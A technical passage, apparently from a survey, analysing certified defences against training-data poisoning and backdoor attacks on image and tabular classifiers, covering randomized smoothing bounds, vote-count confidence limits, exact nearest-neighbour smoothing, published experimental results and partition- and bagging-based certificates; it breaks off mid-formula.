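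Weber and colleagues trained 1,000 models each for MNIST and CIFAR-10, and 200 for ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. They set the error rate α to 0.001. They describe both limits in step 3 as lower limits, but the certificate is valid only if p_B is an upper limit.

The stored noise image, which Weber and colleagues seed with the hash function SHA-256, makes the test image resemble the noisy training images. The proof still holds because the noise image counts as part of the base learner. In the experiments, it raised certified accuracy considerably.

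The proof does not seem to support Weber and colleagues' claim that fresh noise for each vote would weaken the bound. The Gaussian certificate compares two training sets for the same test image, and fresh test noise would have the same distribution in both cases. It would therefore not make the datasets easier to tell apart, and β* would stay the same. Seeding the noise is still useful in practice because the stored models then always give the same answer for the same image.

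### From a vote count to a probability

Suppose 950 of 1,000 models vote for A. The true share could be 95%, but it could also be 94% with a slightly lucky sample. The Clopper–Pearson method, published in 1934, finds the lowest share that is still reasonably compatible with the count. If k of N models vote for A, the lower limit is the value of p for which

the probability of k or more votes for A, out of N = α.

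If the true share were any smaller, a count this high would be even less likely. The lower limit therefore exceeds the true share with probability at most α, whatever the true share is. Software usually calculates it as the α quantile of a beta distribution with parameters k and N − k + 1. The upper limit for a rival with k votes is the 1 − α quantile of a beta distribution with parameters k + 1 and N − k.

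For 950 votes out of 1,000 and α = 0.001, the lower confidence limit on the true vote share is about 92.5%. The two-class bound then gives a radius of 1.44σ, compared with 1.64σ if the defender knew that the true share was 95%.

Voráček points out that Clopper–Pearson limits are conservative and proposes an optimal version that uses an extra random number. For a unanimous vote of 1,000 models, this version would typically raise the radius from 2.46σ to about 2.50σ. Voráček also uses confidence sequences, limits that stay valid as the sample grows. They would let a defender stop training models once the votes were clear enough, instead of fixing N in advance.

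### The ceiling set by the number of models

p_A can be below 1 even when every model votes for A. If p_A were 0.9931, for example, 1,000 models would all vote for A with probability 0.9931¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.001. The best possible lower limit on p_A is therefore α^(1/N), and the certified radius cannot exceed σΦ⁻¹(α^(1/N)). The table gives this maximum for α = 0.001.

| Models (N) | Highest possible p_A | Largest possible radius |
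|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.966 | 1.83σ |
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 2.46σ |
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 3.20σ |
| 100,000 | 0.999931 | 3.81σ |
| 1,000,000 | 0.9999931 | 4.35σ |

Each tenfold increase in N makes the uncertain share, 1 − p_A, about ten times smaller, but the tails of the normal distribution shrink so quickly that this adds only a little to the radius. Training a million models instead of 1,000 raises the ceiling on the radius by about three quarters. Accepting a larger chance of error doesn't help much either. With 1,000 models, raising α from 0.001 to 0.01 increases the ceiling from 2.46σ to 2.60σ.

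The ceiling also limits how many poisoned images a certificate can cover. For triggers with a norm of 0.1, the settings of Weber and colleagues allow at most 151 poisoned images on MNIST (σ = 0.5), 24 on CIFAR-10 (σ = 0.2) and 13 on ImageNette (σ = 0.2). To cover a full-contrast change to one pixel in each of ten training images with σ = 0.5, a defender would need more than 50 billion models that all agreed.

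Wang and colleagues trained slightly too few models to certify robustness to the smallest standard backdoor, which alters three entries. With their noise at ρ = 0.9, this certification requires p_A to be above 0.999314. They trained 10,000 models, and even a unanimous vote of 10,000 gives a lower limit of only 0.999309. About 70 more models, all voting the same way, would have been enough.

On a graph of certified accuracy against radius, accuracy drops suddenly to zero at the ceiling. With the 100,000 votes per test image that Cohen and colleagues used, the ceiling for σ = 0.25 is about 0.95. Their certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at that noise level was 25% at a radius of 0.75 and zero at a radius of 1. Weber and colleagues saw similar sudden drops. More votes would move the drop to a larger radius, so it doesn't mean that the predictions become fragile there.

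Cohen and colleagues took 110 seconds to certify one ImageNet image with that many votes. In a backdoor certificate, each vote requires training another model.

### One set of models for many test images

A defender can train N models once and use them for every test image, as Wang and colleagues suggest. With α = 0.001, on average at most 0.1% of test images get a radius that is too large, but because all the images share the same models, an unlucky set of models can produce many errors at once. Cohen and colleagues drew new noise for each test image, so their errors were independent.

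Wang and colleagues propose dividing α by the number of test images, so that the chance of any certificate being wrong is at most α. For 1,000 test images, this means an error rate of one in a million for each image. With 1,000 models, the largest certifiable radius then falls by about 10%, from 2.46σ to 2.21σ.

This correction still assumes that nobody chose the test images after seeing the models. An attacker who could query the finished models might search for an image on which these 1,000 happen to agree more often than such models usually do, and the calculated p_A could then be too high. Drawing fresh noise for every query would prevent this for a certificate against evasion, but here fresh noise would require the defender to train new models.

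### An upper limit for every rival

The radius formula requires p_B to be at least as large as the true vote share of every label except A. The label that came second in the sample may not be the true runner-up. If A gets 600 of 1,000 votes and each of nine rivals gets 44 or 45, which rival comes second is a matter of chance.

The usual solution is a Bonferroni correction, in which the defender calculates a confidence bound for each of the C classes with an error rate of α/C. The chance that any of the bounds is wrong is then at most α, even though the counts depend on one another. Jia, Cao and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Robustness for Top-k Predictions against Adversarial Perturbations via Randomized Smoothing*, used this correction to certify that a label stays among the k most common ones. They rejected two older methods for bounding several classes at once. One requires an expected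 count of at least five for every label, which many of ImageNet's 1,000 classes do not reach, and the other meets the chosen error rate only approximately.

The correction reduces the radius only slightly. With ten classes and α = 0.001, each limit has an error rate of 0.0001. If all 1,000 models vote for A, the lower limit for A falls from 0.9931 to 0.9908, and the upper limit for every rival is 0.0092. The radius falls from 2.46σ to 2.36σ, or about 4%. With a thousand classes, the radius would be 2.21σ.

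The two-class bound sets p_B = 1 − p_A, so it needs only one limit, which can use the whole error rate without correction. Cohen and colleagues chose this shortcut because, in their experience, most of the remaining votes usually went to one class.

The table compares the radii for 1,000 models, ten classes and a total error rate of 0.001.

| Votes | Two-class bound | Runner-up bound, error rate split ten ways | Runner-up bound, error rate split two ways |
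|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 for A | 2.46σ | 2.36σ | 2.43σ |
| 900 for A, 100 for B | 1.11σ | 1.08σ | 1.10σ |
| 600 for A, 44 or 45 for each rival | 0.13σ | 0.77σ | 0.80σ |

The shortcut gives a radius a few percent larger when the vote is unanimous or only one other class gets a substantial share. When the votes are scattered, the runner-up bound gives a radius about six times as large as the shortcut's, even after the correction.

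A defender can do slightly better still by splitting the error rate in two, half for A and half for the rivals, however many classes there are. This works if the defender chose A in advance, using votes from a separate group of models. Let B be the rival with the largest true share, which may not be the rival with the most votes. The defender uses the upper limit for the rival with the most votes. Because the upper limit rises with the vote count, this is at least as high as the limit for B. The limit for B is too low with probability at most α/2, so the limit the defender uses is too low with probability at most α/2 as well. The last column of the table shows the result.

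An error rate of α/2 for each limit is low enough when A is fixed in advance, because the certificate then needs only the two limits described above. Delattre and colleagues argue that this rate is too high, and they criticise earlier work, including Voráček's, for using it. Limits at α/2 can fail too often if more than two have to hold at once, or if the defender picks the classes by looking at the same votes.

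Delattre and colleagues reduce the correction by grouping classes. They first draw 100 votes and put the leading class in one group, the second class in another and all the others in a third. As long as the third group has more votes than the second class, they keep moving its largest class into a group of its own. They then draw 10,000 new votes and divide α by the number of groups. Grouping works because an upper limit on a group's total share is also an upper limit for every class in it.

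Three to five groups were usually enough for ImageNet's 1,000 classes. The two-class bound worked better at low noise, and the full Bonferroni correction worked better at high noise, where votes were more scattered. Grouping came close to the better method in both cases and beat both methods at some intermediate noise levels.

The procedure in *Integrating uncertainty quantification into randomized smoothing based robustness guarantees* first tests whether the sample clearly identifies the winner and the runner-up. It abstains if there is no clear winner and uses the two-class bound if there is no clear runner-up. This test makes it reasonable to calculate limits for only two classes, but it can pick the wrong ones, so its error rate adds to the total.

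RAB's inference procedure includes none of these safeguards. It picks the top two labels and calculates their limits from the same votes, and Weber and colleagues describe limits with an error rate of α each. The stated 0.1% chance of error is therefore not strictly proved. A defender could fix this by choosing A with a small extra group of models and halving the error rate for each limit, which lowers the ceiling for 1,000 models only from 2.46σ to 2.43σ.

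A defender who wants only the smoothed classifier's label, not a radius, needs far fewer votes. Cohen and colleagues compare the counts of the top two labels and test whether a fair coin could plausibly have produced such a lead. A theorem of Hung and Fithian shows that this test needs no correction for the number of classes. On ImageNet, with noise added to the test images, the procedure abstained on 12% of images when it used 100 votes, 4% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000.

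An attacker can exploit abstention. Cohen and colleagues note that a change just inside the certified radius may leave A only slightly ahead, and a limited sample is then often too small to identify the winner. The smoothed classifier would still return A with infinitely many votes, but in practice the procedure abstains.

### Nearest neighbours without sampling

For some simple learners, such as the linear classifiers of Rosenfeld and colleagues, the defender does not need to sample votes. Weber and colleagues showed how to calculate the exact vote shares for K-nearest-neighbour classifiers with Gaussian noise on the training inputs.

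To label a test input, such a classifier finds the K most similar training examples and returns their most common label. Weber and colleagues used K = 3 and measured similarity by distance, rounded to one of L = 200 levels. If two examples are at the same level, the one that comes first in the dataset counts as more similar.

An exact calculation is possible because the noise affects the label only through the distances. The squared distance between a test input and a noisy training example, divided by σ², follows a noncentral chi-squared distribution. This distribution depends only on the number of features and the original distance relative to σ, so the defender can calculate the probability that an example ends up at each level. The noise on different examples is independent, so the defender can multiply these probabilities.

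Suppose K = 1, with three training examples and only two levels, near and far. The first example has label A and is near in 90% of noisy datasets. The other two have label B and are near in 20% and 10%. A wins whenever its example is near, because it comes first in the dataset. It also wins when all three are far, which happens with probability 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.072. The defender can therefore compute A's exact vote share, 97.2%, and the certified radius, 1.91σ, without training or sampling anything.

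For larger K, the algorithm works with tallies of how many of the K nearest neighbours belong to each class. With three neighbours and two classes, the possible tallies are 3–0, 2–1, 1–2 and 0–3. For each tally, the algorithm considers every training example that could be the K-th nearest and every level at which it could be. Once that example and its level are fixed, the number of nearer examples in one class is independent of the number in any other, so the algorithm can multiply one probability per class. It computes these probabilities by including the training examples one at a time. Adding up the products for all the tallies that A wins gives A's exact vote share.

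Weber and colleagues give the running time as proportional to

K^(2+C) · n² · L · C,

where n is the number of training examples and C the number of classes. Because C is in the exponent, exact smoothing looks hopeless with many classes. For K = 3, the first factor is 81 with two classes and 531,441 with ten.

But the formula greatly overstates the number of tallies. It allows each class to have up to K neighbours regardless of the others, whereas the entries of a real tally must add up to K. The number of such tallies is

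(K + C − 1)! / (K! · (C − 1)!).

| Classes (C) | Combinations counted by the formula, 3^C | Possible tallies for K = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9 | 4 |
| 10 | 59,049 | 220 |
| 100 | about 5 × 10⁴⁷ | 171,700 |
| 1,000 | about 10⁴⁷⁷ | 167,167,000 |

For a fixed K, the number of tallies grows roughly as C^K, which is polynomial in C. Listing every tally is easy with ten classes but would be slow with a thousand. The algorithm could avoid listing them all. For each possible winner and each number of neighbours the winner might have, it could go through the other classes one at a time, tracking only how many neighbours they account for so far and leaving out any case in which one of them beats the winner. The work would then grow roughly with the square of the number of classes. Exact smoothing with many classes is therefore tractable, and the exponential running time comes from the way Weber and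 colleagues count the steps.

Their own measurements also suggest this. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, which have ten classes each, the algorithm took about 2.5 seconds to certify one input, which was two to three times faster than RAB with neural networks on MNIST and six to seven times faster on CIFAR-10. By the stated formula, even 60 training examples would require almost 4 trillion steps. The n² term is a more serious obstacle for large datasets, although for K = 1 the time can grow in proportion to n.

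Since the vote shares are exact, the certificate has no error rate and the radius has no upper limit. Weber and colleagues found that their nearest-neighbour classifiers kept some certified accuracy at larger radii for this reason. But these classifiers are too simple for most image tasks, because the pixel distance between two images is a poor guide to whether they show the same thing.

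## Certified accuracy measured in experiments

The certified radius depends on what share of the trained models vote for the winning class, which only experiments can show. The first experiments used two-class tasks. Later ones used ten classes and added attacks that the certificates had to cover in full, and certified accuracy was much lower.

### Two digits and 100 training images

Wang and colleagues tested their discrete noise on MNIST images of 1s and 7s, with 100 images for training and 1,000 for testing. They turned every pixel black or white and kept each pixel and label unchanged with probability 0.9. The task was small enough for them to train 10,000 two-layer neural networks.

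The smoothed classifier correctly labelled 36% of the test images with a certificate against two altered entries. An entry is a training pixel, a training label or a pixel of the test image. This certified accuracy is low for a two-class task, because a classifier that always predicts 1 would reach about 50%.

The noise makes it hard to improve certified accuracy. On average, it flips 7,840 of the 78,400 training pixels, 10 of the 100 labels and 78 pixels of the test image. A prediction can be certified against two altered entries only if more than 99.4% of the networks trained with this noise predict the same class.

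This result does not cover standard backdoors, which alter at least three entries. It does cover the smallest clean-label backdoor, which turns on one pixel in one training image and the same pixel in the test image.

Weber and colleagues say that an earlier technical report on smoothing against backdoors has no "evaluation or analysis". If they mean the report by Wang and colleagues, they are mistaken, because it contains this experiment.

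### Two-class tests with Gaussian noise

Weber and colleagues posted eight versions of their own paper between March 2020 and August 2023, and the experiments changed along the way. An early version concentrates on three two-class tasks:

- 0 or 1, from MNIST, with 12,665 training images
- aeroplane or bird, from CIFAR-10, with 10,000
- cat or dog, from ImageNet, with 20,000.

The attacker added images of the first class that contained a trigger and labeled them as the second class. The trigger was a single pixel, a group of four pixels, or a random pattern blended into the whole image. The weaker attack used a trigger with a norm of 0.1 in 2% of the training data, and the stronger attack used one with a norm of 1 in 10%.

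The published tables list certified accuracy by radius, where the radius is the total distance S over the whole training set. Comparing a radius with an attack requires converting it into a number of poisoned images. If each pattern has a norm of 0.1, a radius of 0.5 covers (0.5/0.1)² = 25 poisoned images. The table below gives this conversion for the weaker one-pixel attack, with σ = 2 on MNIST and σ = 1 on the other two tasks.

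| Task | Accuracy | Certified for 4 poisoned images | for 25 | for 100 | for 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 100% | 99.9% | 99.8% | 99.3% | 70.8% |
| Aeroplane or bird | 79.0% | 71.4% | 55.5% | not listed | not listed |
| Cat or dog | 81.6% | 74.0% | 58.0% | not listed | not listed |

The attacker poisoned about 250 images on MNIST, 200 on CIFAR-10 and 400 on ImageNet. On MNIST, the certificate covered the whole attack for at least 70.8% of the test images. The largest radius listed covers only an eighth of the poisoned images on CIFAR-10 and a sixteenth on ImageNet.

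The certificates do not cover the stronger attack, because its total size is between about 32 and 45, depending on the task, and no certified radius in these experiments could exceed about 3. The certificates still hold for smaller changes, but they do not show that the smoothed classifier would have given the same answer without the attacker's patterns.

Part of the shortfall comes from how this version estimated the votes. Weber and colleagues used Hoeffding's inequality, which subtracts a fixed margin from the observed vote share:

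p_A = (observed share) − √(log(1/α) / (2N)).

With 1,000 models and α = 0.001, the Hoeffding margin is 0.059, so even a unanimous vote gives a p_A of only 0.941 and a radius of 1.57σ. Clopper–Pearson would give 2.46σ for the same votes. The ImageNet experiment used 200 models, which limits the radius to 1.12σ with Hoeffding's inequality and 1.83σ with Clopper–Pearson. At σ = 1, neither radius covers the weaker attack, which has a total size of 2. With Clopper–Pearson, the defender would need just over 300 models, all voting the same way.

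This margin also distorts the comparison between noise levels. On ImageNet, raising σ from 0.5 to 1 lowered certified accuracy at radius 0.2 from 81.0% to 74.0%, but raised it at radius 0.5 from 23.0% to 58.0%. Certifying a radius of 0.5 required at least 195 of the 200 networks to agree at σ = 0.5, but only 165 at σ = 1. Training more networks at σ = 0.5 would probably have narrowed the gap at that radius.

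Weber and colleagues used one σ for every training image. *Cert-SSB* (2025) instead fits the noise to each sample. The Gaussian proof extends easily to different noise levels if the defender fixes them in advance. When image i has noise σᵢ, the condition becomes

√(Σ‖δᵢ‖²/σᵢ²) < ½ · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)),

so a change to an image with twice the noise counts half as much. A defender who chooses the levels by looking at poisoned data needs a further argument, because the attacker's changes could then affect the noise as well as the images.

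The shape of the trigger made little difference in the weaker attack but a large difference in the stronger attack on MNIST. With σ = 1, certified accuracy at radius 0.5 was 98.5% for the blended pattern, 79.6% for the single pixel and 53.0% for the four pixels. The Gaussian formula treats all patterns of the same norm alike, so these differences come from the votes. A bright spot in a fixed place was probably easier for the networks to learn through the noise than a faint pattern over the whole image.

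Weber and colleagues also varied the amount of training data and found that more data raised certified accuracy, though less so at small radii. However, more data may not favour the defender if the attacker can always poison 2% of it. Quadrupling the dataset then quadruples the number of poisoned images, which halves the permitted norm of the pattern for the same votes.

### Certificates for the attacker's label

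Besides certified accuracy, Weber and colleagues report the certified rate, which also counts certified predictions that are wrong. The two figures are almost identical on the two-digit task but differ on aeroplanes and birds. There, under the weaker one-pixel attack with σ = 1, the smoothed classifier certified 88.0% of the test images at radius 0.05, but only 76.8% were both certified and correct.

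A later version reports a much larger gap between certified rate and certified accuracy for the stronger attack. These results are for networks trained with DP-SGD, a differentially private method that limits the influence of each training example. With σ = 0.5, the certified rate at radius 0.05 was 93.9% and the certified accuracy was 56.4%, so 37.5% of the images were certified for the wrong label. With only two classes, the wrong label for a marked image from the first class is the one the attacker wanted.

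These certificates are valid, but a radius of 0.05 is tiny compared with the attack. Even a much larger radius might not have helped, because the certificate leaves the attacker's false labels in the training data. Some of the errors are also unrelated to the attack, since these networks mislabelled 28% of clean images.

### Differentially private training

Weber and colleagues expected DP-SGD to produce more decisive votes, because it already makes a model less sensitive to individual examples. According to the abstract of the June 2020 version, models trained with DP-SGD achieve better certified bounds, and the early MNIST results support that. The table shows certified accuracy against the stronger one-pixel attack.

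| Training | σ = 1, radius 0.5 | σ = 1, radius 1 | σ = 2, radius 1 | σ = 2, radius 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 79.6% | 0% | 74.4% | 0% |
| DP-SGD | 99.1% | 90.4% | 94.8% | 26.5% |

In later versions, Weber and colleagues withdraw the claim and report no significant improvement over ordinary training. They blame the difficulty of training neural networks with DP-SGD, and add that extra Gaussian noise may not help a model that is already smooth.

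High certified accuracy can also mean that the attack was weak to begin with. In the later MNIST results for DP-SGD, the attack success rate is only 0.2% to 0.6%, so a certified accuracy above 99% is less impressive.

### Nearest neighbours and spam

With the exact method for nearest-neighbour classifiers, the number of models no longer limits the certified radius. On the two-digit task with σ = 1 and the weaker attack, a classifier using five neighbours had a certified accuracy of 100% at radius 2. The neural networks in the early version had 0% at that radius, because Hoeffding's inequality limited their certified radius to 1.57. However, the attack had a success rate of zero against nearest neighbours, so the certificates covered predictions that were already safe from this attack.

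On aeroplanes and birds, with σ = 0.5 and the weaker one-pixel attack, the nearest-neighbour classifier had about the same certified accuracy as the networks at radius 0.2 (69.4% versus 68.7%) and a higher one at radius 0.5 (53.5% versus 29.5%). The ceiling again explains some of the difference at radius 0.5.

Weber and colleagues also tried the method on Spambase, a collection of 4,601 emails, each described by 57 numbers. They trained on 80% of the emails. The trigger here changes one of the 57 numbers instead of one pixel. The table gives results on marked emails. The last two columns show how certified accuracy fell from the smallest radius they tested, 0.05, to the largest.

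| Attack | σ | Accuracy | Smallest radius | Largest radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norm 0.1, in 2% of emails | 1 | 85.6% | 84.2% | 74.4% |
| Norm 0.1, in 2% of emails | 2 | 91.3% | 90.5% | 75.7% |
| Norm 1, in 10% of emails | 1 | 70.9% | 68.6% | 40.0% |
| Norm 1, in 10% of emails | 2 | 51.2% | 47.8% | 12.0% |

More noise helped slightly against the weaker attack but hurt badly under the stronger one. In the last row, the classifier certified 93.2% of the emails at the smallest radius, and about half of those certified labels were wrong. The stronger attack succeeded 45.2% of the time. Its total size was about 19, and the largest radius tested was at most 1, so these certificates do not cover that attack either.

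### From two classes to ten

A later version adds ten-class classifiers for MNIST and CIFAR-10. The attacker still aimed to have a 0 classified as a 1, or an aeroplane as a bird, and added the four-pixel trigger, with a norm of 0.1, to 2% of the training data. The table compares these results with the early two-class results for the same trigger and noise.

| Dataset and noise | Classes | Accuracy | Certified at radius 0.2 | at radius 0.5 |
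|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, σ = 1 | 2 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| MNIST, σ = 1 | 10 | 94.1% | 91.7% | 85.2% |
| MNIST, σ = 2 | 2 | 100% | 99.9% | 99.8% |
| MNIST, σ = 2 | 10 | 55.2% | 48.7% | 38.6% |
| CIFAR-10, σ = 0.5 | 2 | 83.8% | 69.6% | 28.4% |
| CIFAR-10, σ = 0.5 | 10 | 54.6% | 42.6% | 26.2% |
| CIFAR-10, σ = 1 | 2 | 79.4% | 70.2% | 54.6% |
| CIFAR-10, σ = 1 | 10 | 39.3% | 33.0% | 24.5% |

At σ = 2 on MNIST, certified accuracy at radius 0.5 is 61 percentage points lower with ten classes than with two, though Weber and colleagues call the ten-class accuracy "slightly lower" and attribute the difference to the harder task. Noise that leaves a 0 distinguishable from a 1 can evidently make it very hard to tell ten digits apart.

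On CIFAR-10, certified accuracy is lower with ten classes than with two mostly because the networks are less accurate. The share of correct predictions that the smoothed classifier certified at radius 0.2 fell only from 83% to 78% with σ = 0.5, and from 88% to 84% with σ = 1. On MNIST with σ = 2, the votes also became less decisive. At radius 0.5, the classifier certified almost all its correct predictions with two classes but only 70% with ten.

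The comparison does not isolate the effect of the number of classes. Guessing is right half the time with two classes and a tenth of the time with ten, and MNIST's 0s and 1s are an unusually easy pair to tell apart. The estimation method also seems to have changed in a way that favours the ten-class results. With σ = 0.5, the ten-class MNIST classifier had a certified accuracy of 71.5% at radius 1, which is 2σ, but Hoeffding's inequality with 1,000 models could not have given a radius above 1.57σ.

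Less noise worked better on the ten-class tasks. On MNIST with σ = 0.5, accuracy was 98.9% and certified accuracy at radius 0.5 was 95.3%. On CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.25, accuracy rose to 66.9% and certified accuracy at radius 0.2 rose to 45.3%, but certified accuracy at radius 0.5 was only 11.5%. A defender with ten classes therefore has to use a smaller σ, which reduces the largest radius that can be certified.

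### Counting only the attacks that worked

By August 2022, Weber and colleagues' main experiments were ten-class tasks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNette. The trigger had a norm of 0.1, and the attacker poisoned 10% of the training examples on MNIST and 5% on the other two. Certified accuracy was about 23–25% on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 9–16% on ImageNette.

These figures are lower than the 95.3% in the earlier ten-class test on MNIST, but a radius of 0.5 in that test covers only 25 poisoned images. The later procedure issues a certificate only if it covers all the poisoned images the defender assumes there are.

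The later figures also leave out many test images, because Weber and colleagues counted only the inputs on which the attack had succeeded against an undefended model. That model therefore scores zero by construction, and a smoothed classifier's score excludes its correct predictions on inputs where the attack had failed.

Suppose the attacker marks 1,000 test images and fools the ordinary model on 500 of them. If the smoothed classifier is correct and certified on 125 of those 500, Weber and colleagues would report 25%. They leave out the other 500 images. The smoothed classifier might be correct and certified on all of those or none, so its certified accuracy over all 1,000 images could be anywhere from 12.5% to 62.5%.

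A success rate of one half is realistic, since the earlier ten-class MNIST test lists 50.1%. In general, if the attack beats the ordinary model on a share s of the inputs and the certified accuracy on those is c, then the certified accuracy on all inputs lies between

c · s and c · s + (1 − s).

The true value is probably well above the minimum, because inputs on which the attack failed against an ordinary model are likely to be easier to certify. But the 23–25% is not comparable with Rosenfeld and colleagues' figures for label flipping or the early two-class results, because those count all the test images. Comparing MNIST with ImageNette is also difficult, because the attack may have succeeded against the ordinary model on a different share of each dataset's images.

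To keep the number of poisoned images small, Weber and colleagues took networks already trained on other data and continued training them (fine-tuning) on small subsets of the data. Their certificates can cover at most 151, 24 and 13 poisoned images on the three datasets, so at the poisoning rates above, no certificate would have been possible if the noisy training sets had contained more than about 1,500, 480 and 260 images, respectively.

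Fine-tuning also greatly reduces the computation needed to train hundreds of networks. Weber and colleagues suggest it for large datasets, assuming the starting network is clean. The proof then covers only the fine-tuning data. An attacker who poisoned the original training data could have left a backdoor in the starting network, and every model in the vote would inherit it.

### Against defences without proofs

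Weber and colleagues also measured how often the smoothed classifier labelled attacked images correctly, whether or not it could certify the label. On ImageNette, it did so for over 30% of the images, roughly two to three times the certified share. The gap consists of predictions that other attacks of the same size could have changed and predictions that were safe but that the method could not certify. In an earlier version of the paper, they described certified accuracy as a "relatively tight lower bound" on actual robustness, which is hard to reconcile with the ImageNette figures.

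Weber and colleagues compared this accuracy with that of six empirical defences. The smoothed classifier beat about half of them on MNIST and ImageNette and all of them on CIFAR-10. They attribute the CIFAR-10 result to the networks' low accuracy on clean images. Defences that look for poisoned examples in a network's internal representation, or try to reconstruct the trigger from the model, need a network that has learned the task well, but adding noise doesn't. Mixup, a defence that trains on blends of images, was also less affected than the others.

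The smoothed classifier still performed well against an all-to-all attack, while many of the other defences failed. In this attack, the trigger shifts each class to a different wrong label instead of sending them all to one target. Weber and colleagues also applied their method to support vector machines, a simpler kind of classifier, on three tabular datasets. Several of the empirical defences do not work on these models because they have no internal layer to inspect.

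In an evasion test, however, the smoothed classifier behaved much like an ordinary model, as expected, since the certificate does not cover changes to the test image.

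## Comparison with certificates that count poisoned examples

The Gaussian certificate bounds the combined size of the attacker's changes, so a strong pattern in many images soon exceeds the bound. Other certificates limit only how many training examples the attacker adds, removes or alters, and allow any change to each one. These methods train each model on a small part of the data, so a poisoned example affects only a few of the voting models.

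### One model for each part of the data

In *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020), a hash assigns each training example to one of k parts, and the k models trained on those parts vote on the test input's label. PECAN later extended this scheme to cover changes to the test input.

For images, Levine and Feizi used a simple hash to assign each example to a part. They added up the pixel values, divided by k and took the remainder. Inserting or deleting an example can therefore change only one vote. Altering one can change two, because the new version may land in a different part.

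Training on an unchanged part must always produce the same model, or votes could change without an attack. Levine and Feizi therefore sort the examples in each part before training and fix the random seed.

The certificate is then PECAN's formula without the abstentions. If label A has n_A votes and the runner-up has n_B, the prediction is safe against r insertions and deletions when

r ≤ (n_A − n_B − b)/2,

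where b is again 0 if A would win a tie and 1 if it would lose one. Levine and Feizi give ties to the class with the lower number.

### A vote among ten digits

Suppose 100 models label an image of a handwritten digit as follows.

| Digit | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Votes | 1 | 40 | 7 | 6 | 8 | 4 | 3 | 16 | 5 | 10 |

The predicted label is 1, which leads 7 by 40 votes to 16. If the attacker moves 12 votes from 1 to 7, each has 28 and the label is still 1, because ties go to the lower digit. Moving a thirteenth vote would change the label to 7, by 29 votes to 27. The certificate therefore covers up to 12 insertions and deletions in total, or six altered images, since altering an image counts as one deletion and one insertion. A two-class version would abstain, because it would compare the 40 votes for 1 with the 60 votes for all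 other labels combined.

The two-class bound groups the rival classes together so that the defender has less to estimate. Here the vote counts are exact, so there is no reason to group them. The number of classes does not appear in the formula, but it can affect how much the models disagree.

Levine and Feizi's results show how much the runner-up matters. The last column of the table below gives the number of insertions and deletions at which certified accuracy falls to 50%.

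| Dataset | Classes | Parts | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Changes covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10 | 1,200 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| MNIST | 10 | 3,000 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 50 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 250 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| German traffic signs | 43 | 50 | 73.9% | 89.2% | 20 |
| German traffic signs | 43 | 100 | 35.6% | 55.9% | 4 |

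When the MNIST training set is split into 3,000 parts, each model trains on about 20 images and is wrong slightly more often than right. A label would need 67% of the votes for a two-class bound to certify it against 509 changes to the training set. If the bound uses the actual gap between the top two labels, 49.5% is enough as long as no other label has more than 15.6%.

With 50 parts, the 43 classes of traffic sign were easier to certify than the ten CIFAR-10 classes, so the number of classes matters less than how well a model can learn from a small sample. Increasing the number of parts, k, raises the highest possible radius, k/2, but leaves each model with less data. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that every defence faces this trade-off. Under the conjecture, if accurate prediction takes n clean examples, any defence can tolerate at most about N/n poisoned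 examples in a dataset of N. Partitioning with the most data-efficient learner would then be within a constant factor of the best possible defence. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) improves the certificates somewhat by using each example to train several models, assigned in a fixed pattern.

If the attacker can change only labels, every model can safely train on all the images, using only the labels from its own part. On CIFAR-10, this certified half the test images against up to 392 changed labels, compared with 175 for Rosenfeld and colleagues' method. A defender facing a backdoor can't use this version, because the images may be poisoned too.

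Unlike Weber and colleagues' certificate, the ordinary version covers labels chosen by the attacker, but both hold the test input fixed. According to *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023), the defence works against backdoors if the trigger does not already fool models trained on clean data.

### Random bags instead of fixed parts

Jia, Cao and Gong (2020), in *Intrinsic Certified Robustness of Bagging against Data Poisoning Attacks*, certified bagging, the older technique of training each model on a random sample, or bag, which BagFlip also uses. If a bag holds k examples and the attacker alters r of the n training examples, the bag contains none of the altered ones with probability (1 − r/n)ᵏ. The votes from such bags cannot change, so the overlapping-boxes argument for uniform noise applies, with unaffected bags in place of the overlap. Label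 A stays ahead if

p_A − p_B > 2 · (1 − (1 − r/n)ᵏ).

Jia and colleagues prove that no larger radius can be certified from p_A and p_B alone, apart from tiny rounding terms. *A Framework of Randomized Selection Based Certified Defenses Against Data Poisoning Attacks* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2020) derives similar conditions on the gap for two other ways of drawing random subsets.

If 100 of MNIST's 60,000 training examples are altered, about 15% of bags of 100 examples contain at least one altered example. A then needs a lead of 31 percentage points. A vote of 45% to 10% is enough, while the two-class bound would require A to have more than 65%. In this setting, Jia and colleagues reported a certified accuracy of 91.1%.

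The limited number of models matters much less here than with Gaussian noise. Jia and colleagues trained 1,000 models and divided an error rate of 0.001 among ten classes and 10,000 test images, so even a unanimous vote gives a p_A of only 0.982. This lowers the largest certifiable number of altered examples only from 414 to 393, because the certificate depends directly on the gap. With Gaussian noise, the same p_A gives a radius of 2.09σ, whereas the radius would be infinite if the vote were known to be 100%.

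### How feature and label noise scored zero

Jia and colleagues also compared bagging with Wang and colleagues' noise method on MNIST images of 1s and 7s. The training set had 13,007 images, and both methods used 1,000 models. With 50 poisoned training examples, bagging had a certified accuracy of 96.95%. The noise method and an earlier method based on differential privacy both had 0%.

For the noise method, Jia and colleagues made every pixel black or white, then flipped each training pixel and label with probability 0.3. They chose 0.3 to make the two methods about equally accurate without an attack. They added no noise to the test image, so neither certificate covered changes to it.

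The noise method certifies a number F of altered entries, which Jia and colleagues converted into a number of poisoned examples:

⌊F/(d + 1)⌋,

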